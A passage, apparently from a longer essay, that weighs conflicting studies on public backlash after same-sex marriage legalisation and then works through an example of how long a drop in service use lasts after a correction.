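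Wheaton reports backlash against nearly every major American social law of the past half-century, including the legalisation of same-sex marriage. Other researchers disagree about same-sex marriage. Flores and Barclay, in *Backlash, Consensus, Legitimacy, or Polarization*, tested whether a policy change turns people against a minority, wins them over, divides them or only reflects existing opinion. They found no large or lasting negative reaction among the general public, according to the Williams Institute's *The Effect of Same-Sex Marriage Policy on Mass Attitudes* (2016). *Perceived psychosocial impacts of legalized same-sex marriage*, a review of research on sexual minorities' experiences, also found that studies generally link legalisation with greater public support for these minorities' rights.

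Differences in method may explain part of the conflict. If support rises everywhere but more slowly in states with a new law, a comparison over time shows growing acceptance, while a comparison between states shows backlash. But the study of the bias-testing website also compared states that legalised at different times, and it found the opposite of Wheaton. Its participants were volunteers who visited the site, whereas Wheaton used national surveys.

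None of these studies measured whether people stopped using a service, and someone can resent a rule for years without leaving. The length of any fall in use matters as much as its size. Suppose the harm is again a tenth of the benefit, and a correction cuts use by 20% for two years, after which use fully recovers. Average use over ten years is then 96% of the original level, above the 90% threshold. If resentment keeps use 20% lower for all ten years, average use falls below the threshold.
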